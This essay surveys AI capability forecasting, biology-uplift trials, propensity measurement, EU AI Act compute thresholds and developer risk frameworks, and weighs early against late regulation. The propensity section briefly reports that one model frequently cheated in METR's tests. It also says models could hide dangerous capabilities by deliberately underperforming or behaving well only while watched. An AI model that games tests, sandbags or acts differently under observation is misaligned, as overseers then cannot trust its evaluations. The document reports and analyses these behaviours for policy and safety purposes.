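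Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities for future events, has a mixed record. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the site, cited by the US grant-maker Coefficient Giving (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster progress than occurred. The results also depend on which questions are counted. One analysis gave users a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than a coin toss, but *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* objects that this came from a small subset of the AI questions. Over a larger set, the forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

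No single correction would fix all these forecasts. Moving every date earlier would have improved the benchmark forecasts but made *AI 2027* less accurate. Benchmarks may be a special case, because forecasters ask about tests that developers are already trying to beat. Angry Birds didn't get that attention, and progress on it was slower than forecast. A mapmaker could reasonably expect faster progress on a task that several large laboratories are working on, and be more cautious about one that only a few university teams have tried.

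### Writing entries that can be judged

Most of the arguments over the 2016 survey come from its wording, so a map that will face a fair test later needs better entries. The laundry task, "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", is one of the clearer ones, yet it leaves out who does the testing and what happens if nobody tries. An entry in a new map could read as follows, with invented numbers:

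There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2029 an outside tester will have published a test in which one robot, without remote control, folds 100 mixed garments at least as fast as the median of 20 shop employees, and shop managers who don't know who folded what reject no more of the robot's work than of the employees'. If nobody has run such a test by then, the entry counts as untested.

Each addition deals with a problem from an older map. Requiring a published result avoids arguments over what is "feasible". The last sentence covers tasks like Angry Birds, where a scorer otherwise can't tell whether attempts failed or people neglected the task. A scorer can calculate a Brier score from a probability with a date, but not from "nowhere near solved". A second probability for a later date would help because many of the 2016 tasks were achieved a few years early or late, and with a single date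 a near miss scores the same as a complete miss.

Very easy entries can inflate a score. Brundage gave a 95% probability to his forecast that no human-level AI would appear in 2017, and called it a "freebie" when he graded himself. A mapmaker can keep such entries but should also report the score without them. Brundage also had to ask experts whether transfer learning had become "impressive", the word he had used in his forecast, and marked that entry as under-specified. Someone other than the mapmaker should read every entry before publication and say what evidence would settle it. The same person could later judge the results, which would be fairer than self-grading.

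The map should also include a date for its own review. The 2016 survey is already due for a second review, because the researchers gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by mid-2026, and Levermore could treat only 8 as due in 2023.

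## Deciding which capabilities need legal and safety attention

A grade shows how well AI systems do a task, but lawmakers and safety teams also have to decide how much the task matters, which a grade doesn't measure. A map might give the same grade to loading a washing machine and to guiding an amateur through making a dangerous virus, though success at the first would reduce housework and success at the second could kill people.

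A higher grade can also mean either less harm or more, depending on whether the harm comes from the system failing or succeeding. A better system for paying invoices does less harm per invoice because it makes fewer mistakes, while a better system for breaking into networks does more harm because more of its attacks succeed.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A success rate covers only part of that probability. In an invented example, one system makes a million payments a year and gets 1% wrong, losing an average of €200 each time, or €2 million in total. Criminals use another system to attempt an attack 50 times a year. One in 1,000 attempts succeeds, and a successful attack costs €100 million. The second system's expected loss is €5 million a year,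 more than the first system's, despite its much lower success rate.

### Four questions to add to a grade

**How severe is the harm?** Severity depends on how many people the harm could reach and whether it can be undone. An epidemic can't be undone, while a company can usually restore its network after an attack.

**Who can get access?** A developer can refuse or cut off customers who use its model over the internet. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download them and remove the safeguards with further training. Access also includes whatever else the harm requires, which may be only a laptop for a phishing campaign but includes a laboratory for a biological weapon.

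In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training access to leading models. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting information that could also be used for harm. The study used 2025 models, so the figure may not describe current filters.

**How long does protection take to prepare?** If a defence takes 24 months to build and the capability is expected in 10 months, starting today leaves 14 months without protection. Waiting a year for better evidence extends that gap to 26 months.

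### From test scores to harm

Language models do very well on biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help works in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests.

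Each person worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

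Partial progress looked better for the AI group, with more of its members reaching each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

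Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology problems. Their novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better on their own than when novices used them.

Both studies used models from about the same period, so weaker models can't explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. The physical work involved probably explains it. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show careful technique. The models also frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner can't easily spot these errors. A "near-solved" grade for biology questions is therefore poor evidence that an amateur could do the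 laboratory work.

But the trial is also poor evidence that amateurs can't do it with today's AI. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, because GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

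### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Whether an AI system acts harmfully also depends on its propensities, or systematic tendencies, such as taking risks or flattering users. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol frequently cheated in METR's tests, and a high time horizon does not indicate this tendency.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure propensities, or a system's tendencies, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the usual models of testing, more ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity, however, can lower it by being too strong or too weak. The researchers ask a system to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the certain payment and $5 for the $500 gamble. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless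 one chooses the $500 gamble.

Their formula multiplies two logistic curves:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that works for the question, a is the steepness, and A scales the peak to 1. For the gamble, the limits are −3 (reckless) and 1 (too cautious). With a steepness of 1.65, the chance of a correct choice is 100% at a propensity of −1, the middle of the range. It falls to about 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

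The researchers pushed models from six families towards or away from four tendencies, including caution about risk and a willingness to answer without knowing. Tendencies measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than either alone. But the tendencies were mild and the questions were mostly easy multiple-choice ones, so the results don't show that the method would work for deception or attempts to avoid oversight.

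Good behaviour in a test is also easier to fake than ability, because a model can behave well while it is being watched but can't produce a proof that is beyond it. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a model could also hide dangerous capabilities by deliberately underperforming.

A model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, matters most when the danger comes from the model acting on its own. When a criminal supplies the goal, the most relevant propensity is the model's tendency to refuse.

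### Three capabilities compared

The table applies the four questions to three capabilities. The entries on severity, safeguards and preparation are rough judgements.

| Question | Persuading strangers | Taking over a poorly defended network | Guiding a novice through making a virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Near-solved (June 2026) | Approaching solution (April 2026) | No grade; one trial (August 2025) |
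| Severity | Usually small per person, but could affect millions | High, though victims can usually recover | Possibly mass deaths |
| Access | Anyone with a chatbot | Developers restrict the strongest tools | Many can ask, but few have a laboratory |
| Safeguards | Weak, since harmful persuasion looks like ordinary writing | Partial | Doubtful |
| Time to prepare | Months for disclosure rules | Years for old equipment | Years for vaccines and checks on DNA orders |
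| Priority | Medium | High | High |

Persuasion has the lowest priority of the three, although it has the best grade. AI already outperforms professional canvassers, but most of the harm would build up gradually, which leaves some time to notice and respond. Persuasion would become a higher priority if someone showed that AI could swing an election in the last few days of the campaign.

Network attacks get a high priority because defending against them takes a long time. By April, AI could take over AISI's simulated network in some attempts, and many hospitals and factories run equipment they can't quickly replace.

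The virus task has no grade yet, but it is still a high priority because the worst outcome is severe and preparations take years.

### What each grade asks for

When a task is near-solved but systems still fail at it, people start to depend on those systems and tend to stop checking them, because most checks find nothing. Product rules can require a developer to publish the failure rate for a stated use, keep records and provide a way for a person to step in. Liability rules decide who pays when something goes wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

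Liability works best when losses are common enough to insure and easy to trace. It is much less useful for catastrophes, which no company could pay for, and for harm caused by criminals using someone else's model. Governments can use the OECD's exposure measure as an early indication of which occupations to watch.

A task that is approaching solution calls for preparation, and the measured rate of improvement indicates how much time is left. Governments can fund outside testers and draft rules that take effect when a system crosses a threshold. Defenders can start with the work that takes longest, which for network attacks means replacing old equipment and using AI to find security holes before attackers do.

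Detailed rules for tasks that are still exceptionally hard would involve too much guesswork. Monitoring takes less work, provided that someone agrees beforehand on a warning sign, who will look for it, and what will happen if it appears. One example is lasting learning after deployment, which could change a model after its safety tests. The warning sign might be a public system that makes measurably fewer repeated mistakes after a month's work, without saved notes. The agreed response could be to repeat the system's safety tests at regular intervals.

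Checking for a warning sign can require a large trial. For the virus task, one sign could be AI doubling the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

### Where EU law draws the line

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on the capabilities of the model as a whole rather than its performance on individual tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

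This standard is relative, so it rises as the best models improve. A model that equals the best of 2025 may later fall below the standard, even though it is no less dangerous. The law partly solves this problem with a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

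An advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before anyone can test the finished model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers can still argue that their model doesn't present systemic risk.

But compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes it as "one of the relevant approximations". The measure includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, but not compute a model uses after release. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) found that the year's gains in reasoning came largely without bigger training runs. A better harness can also improve a system's performance without more training compute.

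The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size and training data, its inputs and outputs, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Another is its reach, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

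A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also consider a model's propensities and the conditions of its use, such as how much human oversight it has. They must define measurable risk levels in advance, for the same reason that anyone mapping capabilities should define "solved" before looking at the scores. According to CSET, the companies still choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

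The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for a company's first report on a serious incident. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
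| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death, so the deadlines aren't ordered by severity alone. One plausible reason is that a breach can spread to other victims while the company investigates.

### Where the developers draw it

The leading developers set their own thresholds in terms of harm. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development.

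Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers giving people with basic technical training significant help with known types of weapon. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

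These thresholds are closer than benchmark scores to what people care about, but they are much harder to test, so someone has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models as a precaution because of the models' knowledge of biology and related fields. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. The laboratory trial suggests that this approach will sometimes restrict models that would have given amateurs little help. That is reasonable when the harm could be an epidemic, but it would be hard to justify for a low-risk capability such as spell checking.

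### How fast thresholds and laws move

OpenAI's cyber rating for its models rose from High to Critical in about seven months. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* records the first High rating at a launch, on 5 February 2026, and *Path to Astra* names GPT-6 Astra as the first Critical model, on 1 September. The table compares this with EU law.

| Change | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating, High to Critical | February 2026 | September 2026 | 7 months |
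| Digital Omnibus on AI, proposal to adoption | November 2025 | July 2026 | Under 8 months |
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| AI Act, proposal to duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| AI Act, proposal to the main duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

The seven months are the time between two company decisions, so they don't directly measure how fast the models improved. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High rating as a precaution, and the model may not have reached that level. If it hadn't, the real change was even faster.

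The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shows that the EU can legislate within months. But it amended an existing law, and one of its main effects was to delay the duties for high-risk AI, such as AI used in hiring. The first of these duties had been due in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

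The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold and its list of high-risk uses without a new law, and it must review the list every year. Even so, a regulator would struggle to keep up if it began work only after a developer announced a new rating.

### The case against legislating early

Lawmakers who act early can prepare for the wrong capabilities. If they had relied on the 2016 survey of researchers, they would have prepared for laundry robots long before AI that excels at mathematics. Forecasts about harm can be just as unreliable. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group in the laboratory trial would finish the core tasks. They greatly overestimated both the completion rates and the difference between the groups.

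A poor rule may also be hard to remove once companies and regulators have adapted to it. Meanwhile, it burdens harmless uses and is hardest on small developers, who can't spread the cost of compliance over many customers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

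Supporters of early action can accept most of this and still reply that preparing is different from restricting. A duty to report incidents doesn't depend on correctly guessing which capability will arrive next. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce risks from AI. Three stood out as effective and feasible: incident reports and the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The survey measured opinions rather than results, but all three would also produce the evidence that cautious lawmakers want.

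Lawmakers can also write duties that begin only when a model crosses a threshold, and let a regulator adjust that threshold. If the capability never arrives, the duty costs little. The Digital Omnibus suggests that postponing a rule is quicker than creating one, so acting too early may be easier to correct than acting too late. This reasoning is weaker for bans and licences, which impose costs immediately.

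The best policy therefore depends on the capability. When harm is small and reversible, as with most office tasks, lawmakers can usually wait for evidence from real use. When the capability is helping people make viruses, it makes sense to fund a larger trial with current models now and to require companies that sell DNA to check their orders. A ban on answering biology questions would be much harder to defend, because it would hurt students and researchers immediately and nobody has measured how much it would improve safety.
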